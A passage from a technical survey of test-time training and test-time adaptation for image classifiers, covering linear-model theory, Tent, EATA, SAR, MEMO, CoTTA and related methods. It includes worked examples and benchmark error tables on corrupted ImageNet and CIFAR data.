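Let Σ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, let w = 1, and let R rotate every input 30 degrees anticlockwise. The frozen model uses only the first coordinate, which lies along 0 degrees, but the correct direction is now 30 degrees.

The clean input (2, 1) has a true value of 2. Rotation changes the input to about (1.23, 1.87), so the frozen model predicts 1.23. The next table covers this input and a second one, (1, −1), whose true value is 1.

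| α | Direction used for (2, 1) | Error for (2, 1) | Direction used for (1, −1) | Error for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.77 | 0° | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 12° | 0.40 | −2° | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 39° | 0.13 | −6° | 0.40 |
| 1 | 57° | 0.24 | −15° | 0.41 |

Mixing in the first input turns the direction toward the correct one, at 30 degrees. It gets there at α ≈ 0.39, where the error is zero, and overshoots at larger α. The second input starts at −45 degrees, so the rotation leaves it at −15 degrees, on the opposite side of the old axis from the correct direction. Mixing it in turns the direction the wrong way, so every positive α makes the prediction worse. Because inputs scatter around the rotated axis, mixing them in helps on average. If they follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the average error is about 0.45 at α = 0 and 0.40 at α = 1.

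The extreme choice, α = 1, looks better in two dimensions than it does in many. Its prediction is the length of the input times w, and length grows with the number of coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, all of variance 1 except the first, a typical input has a length of about 32, while most true values lie within a few units of zero, so in high dimensions the model needs what it learned in training.

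The proof also shows when the strict gain disappears. Let r₁ = Ru₁ be the correct direction after the corruption, and let r₁₁ be the cosine of the angle between it and u₁. As α rises from zero, the alignment of v₁ with r₁ improves at an average rate of

r₁₁ (1 − r₁₁²)

The rate is positive if 0 < r₁₁ < 1. For a rotation of 30 degrees, it is about 0.22. With no corruption, r₁₁ = 1 and the rate is zero. The frozen model's predictions are then exact, so mixing in the test input can only make them worse. Gandelsman and colleagues call the condition very mild, but rotations of 90 degrees or more don't meet it either.

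This calculation doesn't fully prove the theorem. The proof covers only the alignment of two directions, whereas the theorem is about absolute error. Alignment and error need not change together, because v₁ depends on the same input that the model multiplies it by. In the normally distributed example, the average error does fall as α moves away from zero, but the published proof doesn't establish this in general.

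### From the linear model to a deep network

The argument relies mainly on the second assumption, that the label depends on exactly the direction of greatest variation. Reconstruction finds that direction, so whatever improves reconstruction also improves classification. Gandelsman and colleagues call the assumption mild because they take it to mean only that principal component analysis is helpful on the training data, but an exact dependence on one component is a much stronger condition. If the label depended on a direction with little variance, the same procedure would restore the wrong feature. This could happen with a small lesion in a scan, which covers few pixels and adds little to the reconstruction error. Gandelsman and colleagues do say that reconstruction does not guarantee useful features for every task and every shift.

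The result also covers only a narrow class of shifts, rotations of the input space, which destroy no information. Eight of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are forms of noise, blur or JPEG compression, which do destroy information. Gandelsman and colleagues expect the result to hold for any invertible linear transformation, but that would still exclude random noise.

With a single component, the solution is unique except for its sign, but an autoencoder that keeps several numbers can mix them in any invertible way and reconstruct the image equally well, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. A classification head trained on the old arrangement would then fail. In a deep network, the reconstruction loss does not prevent such mixing. It is probably limited because the encoder starts from the source weights and is updated in only a few small steps.

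Those starting weights play the role of Σ in the linear model, and more steps correspond loosely to a larger α. Corrales and Ríos Insua describe the same balance in probabilistic terms. The source model supplies a prior over the weights, and the update multiplies it by exp(−βℓ). Here ℓ is the loss on the unlabelled inputs, and β (not the smoothness constant) sets how much those inputs count relative to the prior. They add that repeating such updates on a stream doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

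If the trade-off carries over, accuracy should rise with the number of steps and later fall. It did so with the AdamW optimiser, but with SGD and momentum it was still rising after 20 steps, so those experiments probably stopped before reaching the optimum. This is compatible with the theory but is not a strong test of it. Gandelsman and colleagues report no measurement of gradient alignment for reconstruction to compare with the 0.93 for rotation.

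*Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) gives a second linear analysis, this time of recovering a signal from noisy measurements. The signals lie in a subspace, and the best estimator projects the measurement onto that subspace and multiplies it by 1/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. The paper proves that test-time training can adapt such an estimator to a shift. But reconstruction is the main task here, so the result doesn't explain the benefit to classification.

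### When the encoder overfits the self-supervised task

In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) looked for cases where the connection between the tasks breaks. They trained a tiny network on points in two interlocking half-moons. The main task was to identify which moon a point belonged to, and the self-supervised task was to identify which side of a straight line it lay on. The network exceeded 99% accuracy on both. They then moved and rotated the points in 150 different ways.

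Ordinary test-time training worked well after mild shifts, but its benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one severe case, where the frozen network scored 50%, the update pushed the decision boundary further from its correct position. The encoder had learned to solve the side-of-the-line task by mapping the points to a region of feature space on which the main head had never been trained.

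Their remedy is to store the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features before deployment, and to add a penalty when the test features drift from them:

L_f = ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

The primed quantities come from the test features. This raised accuracy from 50% to 93% in the severe case. The penalty resembles the (1 − α)Σ term in the linear model because both retain a summary of the training data. Estimating a covariance takes many test inputs, so the penalty can't protect a system that adapts to one image and then resets.

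They also derived what happens in the limit. Assume that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training, that the label frequencies stay the same, and that the feature distributions match, both overall and within each self-supervised class. If the features end up containing nothing about the main label y_m beyond what the self-supervised label y_s reveals, then

accuracy = Σ P(y_s) Σ P(y_m | y_s)²

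where the outer sum runs over self-supervised labels and the inner one over main labels. With two classes and a self-supervised label that agrees with the main one 90% of the time, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. At 70% agreement it gives 58%.

In the rotation task, the software picks the angle without regard to the class, so the angle carries no information about the class. With ten equally common classes, the formula therefore gives a limit of 10%, which is chance. Since rotation does help in practice, useful updates must stop well short of that limit. The formula doesn't apply directly to reconstruction, which has no finite set of labels.

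Liu and colleagues concluded that the self-supervised task should be more informative about the class, and replaced rotation with *contrastive learning*. This trains the network to give two altered copies of one image similar features and to keep different images apart. They tested it on a ResNet-50, adapting on batches of 256 images. The figures are average error rates in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
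|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 29.1 | 61.2 | 12.1 |
| Rotation | 14.3 | 40.4 | 11.0 |
| Feature matching only | 11.9 | 35.8 | 12.1 |
| Contrastive task only | 10.7 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| Contrastive task and feature matching | 9.8 | 34.1 | 9.5 |

Matching the feature statistics, with no self-supervised task, beat rotation on both sets of corrupted images. Some of the gain from test-time training under corruption may therefore come from moving the features back toward the distribution the head was trained on. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is natural and subtle, matching alone did not reduce the error, but the contrastive task did. On a harder shift, from computer-generated objects to real photographs, the contrastive task reduced the error from the frozen model's 58.7% to 25.7%, and adding feature matching reduced it to 22.5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that heads and feature matching in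 practice do not fully meet their assumptions, so the theory may not closely describe the measured results.

*CTA* (2025) addresses the conflict between gradients before deployment. The method trains two identical networks separately, one on labels and one on a self-supervised task. It then trains the self-supervised network to match the outputs of the fixed supervised encoder while continuing with its own task. The resulting encoder is never trained directly on the classification loss, yet it was more accurate and more robust than the supervised encoder it learned to match. This method fits the self-supervised features to the classifier, unlike that of Gandelsman and colleagues, who fit the head to features learned by reconstruction. The paper leaves masked reconstruction with vision transformers for future work.

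### Temporary specialisation

All of these accounts assume that the data have shifted. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) ask why test-time training can help without a shift. They propose that even large models lack the capacity to represent everything in their training data accurately at once. Updating the model for one input can sacrifice knowledge irrelevant to that input and free capacity for what is relevant.

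In their model, the correct output is a linear function of a very large number d₁ of concepts, but each input activates only a small number s of them. The network has to represent these concepts with a much smaller number d₂ of features, so the concepts overlap. In one constructed case with random packing, a single linear head trained on all the data has an expected squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁. With 512 features for 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A head fitted to the k training examples nearest the test input has to separate only a few concepts. Under their assumptions, its squared error is at most of order σ² s log(d₁/s)/k, where σ² measures label noise.

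Their ImageNet experiment took fixed CLIP features and, for each test image, retrained the last layer on nearby labelled training images. This raised accuracy from 78.3% with the ordinary head to 79.4%. They then applied each of ten specialised heads to the entire test set, and accuracy averaged 77.0%, lower than with the ordinary head. The gap was far larger on handwritten digits, where specialised heads reached 99.0% on their own test images but 36.4% on the whole test set. The advantage of specialising over using the ordinary model also shrank as models grew, in both image classification and language modelling, as the capacity explanation predicts.

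But this update uses labelled neighbours, which Hübotter and colleagues retrieve from the training set, as in local learning. They distinguish their setting from adaptation under shift and note that most earlier theory assumed aligned gradients. Their own model justifies that assumption only for a loss computed on labelled neighbours, so it gives no reason to expect aligned gradients from a loss computed on pixels alone. The masked-autoencoder update also left accuracy practically unchanged on unshifted ImageNet images, where some improvement should have appeared if specialisation were the main source of its gains.

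## Updating normalisation layers by making predictions more confident

Masked reconstruction needs a decoder trained before deployment, so an operator who has only a finished classifier can't use it. The operator can still update the classifier's normalisation layers using its internal activations and its predictions.

### Stored statistics and learned parameters

A batch-normalisation layer works on one channel at a time, a channel being the output of one learned filter. For a value x in the channel, the layer computes

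x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, and then y = γx̂ + β

The *statistics* μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. The scale γ and the shift β are ordinary weights learned from labelled data. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch and keeps a running average of each. A frozen model normalises every later input with these averages, even if the channel's mean and standard deviation have changed.

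The simplest correction is to compute μ and σ from the current test batch instead, which requires no loss or gradient. Suppose that a channel had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in training, so the layer normalised a value of 6 to 1. Fog then turns every x into 0.5x + 1. The 6 becomes 4, which the layer normalises to 0 if it uses the stored statistics. But the channel has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in the foggy batch, and with these statistics the layer gives 1 again. Batch statistics cancel any change of the form ax + b with a > 0.

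Real corruptions fit this form only partly. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the correction on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a ResNet-50, using batches of 256 images and weighting the batch and stored statistics equally. The error fell from 79.4% to 49.3% on pixelated images and from 75.6% to 51.5% on fog, but only from 82.1% to 80.0% on defocus blur. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used batches of 64 and no stored statistics, and measured an average accuracy of 31.5%, against 18.0% for the frozen ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues reduced the error of a ResNet-26 from 40.8% to 17.3% with batches of 128. Test-time training with rotation, which needs a specially trained model, had an error of 17.5%.

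The correction relies on the batch containing a typical mix of classes. In a batch of only dog images, the mean includes features common to dogs, and subtracting it removes evidence used to classify them. Small or correlated batches therefore give misleading statistics.

### Why transformers get no such correction

Most vision transformers use *layer normalisation*, which has the same formula but computes μ and σ across all the channels at one position of one image. *Group normalisation*, which some convolutional networks use, computes them across groups of channels within one image. Both do this in training and in use, so they have no stored statistics to replace.

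These layers also correct less of a shift than batch normalisation does. If fog raises one of 768 channels by 5, batch statistics remove the whole increase, because that channel's mean has also risen by 5. Layer normalisation leaves almost all of the increase in place, because the mean across all 768 channels rises by less than 0.01. It does remove a change that affects every channel equally, but it already does this in the frozen model.

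Layer and group normalisation compute their statistics separately for each image, so the other images in the batch can't distort them. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found that networks with these layers adapted more stably than those with batch normalisation when the test stream was irregular. An operator of such a network can change γ and β, but only by computing a loss and its gradient.

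### Tent step by step

Tent supplies the loss and the gradient. It runs as follows:

1. Fix every weight except γ and β in the normalisation layers, and discard the stored statistics.
2. Pass the next test batch through the network, computing μ and σ afresh in each layer, and output the predictions.
3. Average the entropy H of these predictions over the batch and compute its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
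4. Take one step against the gradient, keep the result, and return to step 2.

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C using a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. Averaged over all five severities, the error was 44.0%, against 49.9% with batch statistics alone. The best robust training result they cite, which combined adversarial noise with stylised images, was 47.4%. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Tent reduced the error of a ResNet-26 from 40.8% to 14.3%, but most of this improvement came from the batch statistics rather than the entropy loss. Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-V2, where the shifts are natural and subtle.

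Updating all the weights never improved on the frozen model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then did harm. But updating more weights worked better on VisDA-C, where a classifier trained on rendered 3D models has to recognise real objects. Changing γ and β reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while updating every layer except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%. Updating fewer weights is therefore safer, but it may not be enough for a large shift.

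Tent's gain also depends on keeping the updates, because it builds up over many batches, as harm can too. In 2022 experiments by Niu and colleagues on ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent's error averaged 57.4% when they reset the network only after all the images of one corruption, and 69.4% when they reset it after every batch of 64. Press and colleagues got an error of 68.5% from batch statistics alone with the same network and batch size, so a single step on the entropy added nothing.

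### The gradient ignores whether the prediction is right

Let z_k be the *logit* of class k, the score that the network turns into a probability p_k. The gradient of the entropy is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

For a prediction of (0.6, 0.4), the entropy H is 0.673 and log 0.6 is −0.511. The gradient for the first logit is −0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.673) = −0.097. Gradient descent therefore raises the first logit by 0.097 times the step size and lowers the second by the same amount, without using the label. Cross-entropy training, which uses the label, would raise the first logit by 0.4 times the step size if class one were correct and lower it by 0.6 times the step size if class two were correct.

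With two classes, the gradient is zero when the classes are equally likely, largest when the leading class has a probability of about 82%, and close to zero near certainty. A confident mistake therefore produces only a small gradient, which makes the mistake slightly more confident.

Tent can't adjust each image's logits separately. It sums the gradients over the batch and applies the total to the same γ and β, so gradients from different images can oppose each other. Tent can still reduce error when most predictions are wrong at the start, as they must have been in Niu and colleagues' test on Gaussian noise. Its error was 85.4% when they reset the ResNet-50 after every batch and 71.6% when they kept the updates. Wrong predictions probably scatter over many classes, so their gradients partly cancel, while those of correct predictions have more in common.

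### One class for every image

The lowest possible entropy is zero, and a network can reach it by assigning every image to the same class with full confidence. On ImageNet, such a network would classify one image in a thousand correctly. Changing only γ and β does not prevent this, because a large enough β in the last normalisation layers can favour one class whatever the input.

Wang and colleagues relied on batches to avoid trivial solutions, since many different images have to share the same changes. This makes the one-class solution harder to reach but does not rule it out. In 2023, Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to shuffled images with Gaussian noise. The network remained stable at severity 3, but at severity 5 it came to predict one class for every image. The size of the gradient jumped as this began and then fell almost to zero. By the formula above,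 the gradient vanishes once every prediction is certain, so the entropy loss can't move the network out of this state.

One direct remedy is to reward variety across the batch:

L = (average of H over the images) − H(average prediction)

If all predictions agree on one class, both terms are zero. If half the images confidently go to one class and half to another, the loss falls to −0.69. Minimising this loss is called *mutual information maximisation*, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* lists among the alternatives to plain entropy. SHOT, an earlier method that makes several passes over the collected test data, combines the same two terms. The second term is suitable only when each batch contains a mix of classes. If a camera films only cars for a minute, the loss pushes some correct predictions towards other classes.

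### Averaging over altered copies of one image

*MEMO* (2021) adapts to a single image, so it doesn't need a batch. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the image, averages the predictions for them, and minimises the entropy of that average. If one copy gives (0.95, 0.05) and another gives (0.05, 0.95), each prediction has an entropy of only 0.20, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. To reduce the loss, the network's predictions must be confident and consistent across the copies. According to the paper's abstract, this enforces the invariances built into the alterations. The system then resets the weights, so it keeps nothing learned from earlier images.

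In the 2022 comparison, MEMO reduced the ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 82.0% to 76.1%, a much smaller reduction than Tent's. It needed 64 backward passes per image. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image is a useful check, but the model can predict the same wrong class across the copies.

### Skipping images and protecting important weights

EATA, the method that Niu and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses which images to learn from. They first ran Tent on subsets of the images, sorted by entropy, and found that learning from low-entropy images contributed most, while adding very uncertain ones reduced accuracy. EATA therefore ignores an image if its entropy exceeds E₀ = 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes. For ImageNet the threshold is 2.76. An image below it gets the weight

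S = exp(E₀ − H)

so a nearly certain prediction counts about 16 times as much as one at the threshold.

A second filter skips redundant images. The system keeps a moving average of past predictions and does not update on a new image whose prediction is too similar to that average. Niu and colleagues introduced this filter to save computation. It probably also works against the one-class solution, because once a class dominates the average, further images predicted as that class no longer cause updates.

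On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter and weighting reduced the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7% and nearly halved the backward passes. Adding the redundancy filter reduced the error to 65.0%, with 19,121 backward passes for 50,000 images. Since the weights are always above one, EATA in effect takes larger steps than Tent. Niu and colleagues tested whether this explains the gain by raising Tent's learning rate. Tent's error rose to 72.2% at four times the usual rate and 87.1% at ten times, so larger steps alone don't explain the gain.

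EATA's third part is a penalty on changes to important weights:

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the source value of weight θᵢ, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ωᵢ measures the weight's importance. To estimate ωᵢ, the system takes unlabelled images from normal conditions, treats the source model's predictions as their labels, and averages the squared gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each weight. The original predictions depend heavily on weights with large gradients. The experiments used 2,000 such images, and results were already stable with 300. An operator must collect these images before the shift or find a way to recognise them during it.

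The following results are averages over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, all with the same ResNet-50. Tent and EATA used batches of 64 and started afresh for each corruption.

| Method | Average error (%) | Backward passes per 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 82.0 | 0 |
| Batch statistics mixed with stored ones | 66.5 | 0 |
| MEMO | 76.1 | 3,200,000 |
| Tent | 57.4 | 50,000 |
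| EATA without the penalty | 51.9 | 26,031 |
| EATA | 52.2 | 25,150 |

The penalty is meant to prevent forgetting and barely affects accuracy on the corrupted images. Niu and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the model on the original ImageNet validation images after each corruption. Tent consistently reduced accuracy on these clean images, and the drop grew with the severity of the corruption. When they never reset the weights, Tent's accuracy fell to zero on both clean and corrupted images after the first few corruptions. With the penalty, accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level.

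Halving the backward passes saved little time in practice, partly because standard software computes gradients for a whole batch even when some images have no weight. On one data-centre processor, 50,000 images took 113 seconds with Tent and 102 seconds with EATA.

EATA also helped on ImageNet-R, which depicts objects as paintings and toys rather than in corrupted photographs. The frozen ResNet-50 had an error of 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for Tent and 54.8% for EATA.

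### Seeking flat minima

SAR, from the 2023 paper, starts with the same entropy threshold. Niu and colleagues had found that large gradients preceded the one-class solution, and that many of these came from uncertain images. But some confident images also produce large gradients, and no entropy threshold can remove them. Clipping the gradients did not solve the problem either, because a limit low enough to prevent collapse left almost no improvement over the frozen model.

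SAR instead looks for weights at which a bad step does little damage. It minimises the highest entropy found within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} H(θ + ε)

The optimiser avoids narrow valleys of the loss because a small displacement ε there raises the entropy sharply. An exact solution would be slow, so SAR approximates it with two gradients. It computes the gradient g at the current weights, moves a distance ρ uphill along g, computes a second gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights. SAR perturbs and updates only γ and β.

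As a last safeguard, SAR tracks a moving average of the entropy and restores the source weights if the average becomes very small. SAR uses very low entropy as a sign of collapse, even though lowering entropy is Tent's objective.

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of adding these parts one at a time on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 64. The images arrived sorted by class, which is much harder than the shuffled order in the EATA comparison.

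| Method | ResNet-50 with group normalisation: accuracy (%) | ViT-Base with layer normalisation: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Entropy of all images | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| With the entropy threshold | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| With the flat-minimum loss as well | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| With the reset as well | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The flat-minimum loss raised average accuracy by more than five points on the ResNet but by little more than one on the transformer. On the transformer the reset helped more than the loss did, raising accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1% and on frost from 22.1% to 48.3%. Despite its better average, SAR with all three parts did worse than the frozen model in some conditions. On the ResNet it scored 9.2% against 18.7% on elastic distortion, and 22.5% against 40.4% on snow. The follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds penalties on the features, since collapse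 affects them as well as the predictions.

### Confidence for the wrong reason

All these filters treat low entropy as evidence that a prediction is reliable. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue that a classifier can be confident because of something other than the object, such as the sea behind a bird. Their method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), runs the classifier on each image before and after a transformation that destroys the object's shape, such as shuffling patches of the image. If the probability of the predicted class hardly drops, the shape can't have mattered much to the prediction, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update. It learns from images with low entropy and a large drop, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy and larger drops.

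This tests the reasons for a prediction, which neither EATA nor SAR does, but it assumes that shape is the right evidence. When texture identifies the class, as in sorting fabrics or tissue samples, a good prediction could still produce only a small drop.

### Why minimising entropy helps and then hurts

*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) explains the change by where the network places test images in its feature space. Minimising entropy at first moves the test images' features close to those of the training images, and accuracy rises, but after many steps it moves them far from the training features and accuracy falls.

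The loss allows this because, for a linear classification head, moving a feature further from the boundary between two classes widens the gap between their logits and reduces the entropy, even if no training image produced such a feature. The entropy formula has no term that limits how far the features move. Liu and colleagues found a similar failure in their half-moon experiment, where the self-supervised task moved points to a region where the main head had no training data.

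However, Wang and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-100-C with Gaussian noise, replacing the batch statistics moved the features closer to those of the uncorrupted images, while Tent moved them further away. Tent instead brought the features closer to those of a model adapted with the true labels. This was only one corruption, but it suggests that entropy minimisation can also help without returning the features to those seen in training.

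Wang and colleagues also compared the change in entropy with the change in cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-100-C. Entropy and loss usually both fell, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. The size of the drop in entropy is therefore a poor measure of how much the predictions have improved.

### Overconfidence after adaptation

Minimising entropy raises a model's confidence without evidence that more of its predictions are correct, which can harm calibration. Calibration worsened in the CLIP experiments of Kojima and colleagues, where the loss, like MEMO's, was the entropy of an averaged prediction. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, argue that Tent and SAR do not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. *Model uncertainty* comes from the network's limited knowledge of the new conditions, and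 adaptation may reduce it. *Data uncertainty* comes from the image, as when heavy noise has erased the details that separate two breeds of dog. No update can restore those details, so confidence on such an image should stay low.

Tan and colleagues propose a version of EATA with a different loss. For each image, the system compares the full network's prediction with that of a randomly chosen part of the network, and trains the two to agree. This reduces model uncertainty without forcing every prediction to be confident. If the two predicted classes differ, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, so the system raises the prediction's entropy; if they match, it lowers it. The method keeps EATA's filters and penalty, and needs no extra backward passes. *COME* (2024), by Zhang, Bian and colleagues, puts a probability distribution over the class probabilities, so that the loss can leave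 the model uncertain about unreliable images.

Poor calibration also weakens the safeguards in EATA, SAR and DeYO, which all use entropy to decide which images to learn from. Once an update has made the network confident about a wrong class, images it misclassifies this way pass the entropy threshold more easily, and EATA gives the largest weights to those with the most confident predictions.

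## Continual adaptation with a teacher model and restored weights

Tent, EATA and SAR train a network on its own predictions, so a bad update immediately affects what the network learns from next. CoTTA, introduced in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022), uses two copies of the network. The *student* takes a gradient step on every batch, learning from pseudo-labels supplied by the *moving-average teacher*, whose weights slowly follow the student's. To limit forgetting, CoTTA also resets a few randomly chosen student weights to their source values after every step.

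CoTTA works with any finished classifier and needs no source data. Unlike Tent, it updates all of the student's weights.

### How the teacher follows the student

Both copies start with the source weights θ₀. For a given image, let q_c be the probability that the teacher assigns to class c, and p_c the probability that the student assigns to it. The student minimises the *consistency loss*, which is the cross-entropy between the two predictions:

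L = −Σ_c q_c log p_c

The gradient with respect to the student's logit for class k is p_k − q_k, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.3) and the student (0.9, 0.1), a gradient step makes the student less confident, whereas Tent would make it more confident. If the two predictions are identical, the gradient is zero.

After the student's step, the system moves the teacher's weights θ′ a little towards the student's weights θ:

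θ′ₜ₊₁ = m θ′ₜ + (1 − m) θₜ₊₁

Maharana and colleagues give 0.999 as the usual value of the averaging factor m. A single bad step that moves a student weight by 1 then moves the teacher's weight by only 0.001. But if the student stays wrong for thousands of steps, the teacher ends up in the same place. Writing out the average over n steps makes this clearer:

θ′ₙ = mⁿ θ₀ + (1 − m) Σᵢ mⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ

The first term is the source weights' direct share in the teacher. With m = 0.999, this share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The standard CIFAR-10-C test has 150,000 images, or 750 steps at the common batch size of 200. The share is still 47% when that test ends, so the test provides little evidence of how the teacher behaves later.

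### Averaging over altered copies

The teacher's predictions also become less reliable under a large shift. CoTTA therefore sometimes averages them over N randomly altered copies of the image:

q = (1/N) Σᵢ f_θ′(augᵢ(x)) if the source model's confidence in x is below a threshold, and q = f_θ′(x) otherwise

Here f_θ′ is the teacher and augᵢ is the i-th random alteration. Wang, Fink and colleagues treat low confidence from the source model as a sign of a large shift. The source model's weights never change, so this test can't drift along with the student. The threshold matters because averaging sometimes reduced accuracy on images that the source model was already confident about.

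On the CIFAR datasets they used 32 copies with random changes of colour, position and orientation, plus blur and noise, which resemble several of the test corruptions. Adding the averaging to the teacher reduced error by 4.8 points on impulse noise and 2.7 on Gaussian noise, but changed it by less than one point on ten of the 15 corruptions. The benefit may therefore be smaller under shifts that the alterations do not resemble.

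### Restoring weights at random

After each gradient step, the system updates every weight matrix W of the student once more:

W ← K ⊙ W₀ + (1 − K) ⊙ W

W₀ holds the source values, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. K is a random mask of zeros and ones in which each entry is one with probability r. Each weight is therefore reset every 1/r steps on average. Wang, Fink and colleagues report r = 0.01, or 100 steps. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) gives CoTTA's default as 0.001, or 1,000 steps.

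Suppose each gradient step pushes a weight away from its source value by the same amount u. Without restoration, the weight moves by 10,000u in 10,000 steps. With r = 0.001, its average displacement levels off at 999u, and with r = 0.01 at 99u. Restoration thus limits steady drift, but it limits useful adaptation in the same way, because it picks weights regardless of whether they have changed for the better.

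One full step of CoTTA on a batch runs as follows:

1. Run the source model on the batch and measure its confidence.
2. Run the teacher, averaging over altered copies where that confidence is low, to get the pseudo-labels q.
3. Output the teacher's most probable class for each image.
4. Run the student on the unaltered batch, compute L, and take one gradient step on all its weights.
5. Move the teacher's weights towards the student's new weights.
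6. Reset a random share r of the student's weights to their source values.

The system has to store and run three networks. Sójka and colleagues timed a faster version, which uses one altered copy of each image instead of 32, on 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images. It took 40.7 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the frozen model.

### Results on corrupted images and driving scenes

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 under the usual continual protocol, which gives no signal when the corruption changes. The table lists error rates in percent, including those for three of the corruptions to show how each method's error changed over time.

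| Method | Gaussian noise (first) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (last) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 72.3 | 46.7 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 28.1 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| Tent, reset before each corruption | 24.8 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 18.6 |
| Tent, never reset | 24.8 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Moving-average teacher | 27.2 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| With altered copies as well | 24.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
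| With restoration as well (CoTTA) | 24.3 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

Restoration made almost no difference at the start of the stream but reduced the error on contrast by three points, as expected of a method meant to counter slow drift. Without resets, Tent did slightly worse on average than batch statistics alone, so its gradient steps did not help overall. CoTTA also did better than the version of Tent that received a signal at every change.

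On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, and averaged 60.9%. CoTTA averaged 32.5%, compared with 35.4% for batch statistics alone and 46.4% for the frozen model. On ImageNet-C, the average error over ten different orders of the corruptions was 63.0% for CoTTA, 66.5% for Tent and 82.4% for the frozen model.

CoTTA was also tested on a gradual version of CIFAR-10-C, in which each corruption rose from severity 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next began. Its error was 10.4%, compared with 24.8% for the frozen model. Tent collapsed, with an error of 30.7%, even though the corruptions were milder on average than in the abrupt version.

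The driving experiment involved *semantic segmentation*, in which a network assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. The source model was a Segformer, a transformer trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. The model processed 400 real photographs each of fog, night, rain and snow, one image at a time, and went through the sequence ten times.

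| Method | Night, round 1 (mIoU, %) | Night, round 10 | Mean of all rounds and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 40.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| Tent | 40.2 | 29.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 41.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 |

CoTTA kept its small advantage for 16,000 steps, long after the source weights' direct contribution to the teacher had almost disappeared. This is the 2022 paper's best evidence that CoTTA is stable over long runs. But CoTTA did not improve with repetition, even though every round after the first used images it had already processed.

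### What later methods changed

Most of CoTTA's successors keep its general design and replace one part. PETAL (Brahma and Rai, 2023) changes which weights the system restores. Instead of treating all weights alike, as CoTTA does, it estimates each weight's importance from its squared gradient, much as EATA does, and restores those below a threshold. Small changes to these weights have little effect on the current predictions, so restoring them should reduce accuracy only slightly. But it may also do little to undo harm from the updates, because the most important weights keep their updated values.

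RMT, by Döbler, Marsden and Yang, changes the loss. It uses a *symmetric cross-entropy*, which adds a second term with the roles of student and teacher reversed:

L = −Σ_c q_c log p_c − Σ_c p_c log q_c

Suppose the teacher predicts (0.1, 0.9). If the student predicts (0.99, 0.01), the gradient with respect to the student's first logit is 0.89 for the first term and only 0.02 for the second. If the student is undecided at (0.5, 0.5), the gradients are 0.40 and 0.55. The second term therefore adds most where the student is unsure and almost nothing where it confidently disagrees with the teacher. This protects a correct student from a wrong pseudo-label, but does little to correct a confidently wrong one. Maharana and colleagues add that RMT filters out unreliable images before they can influence the teacher.

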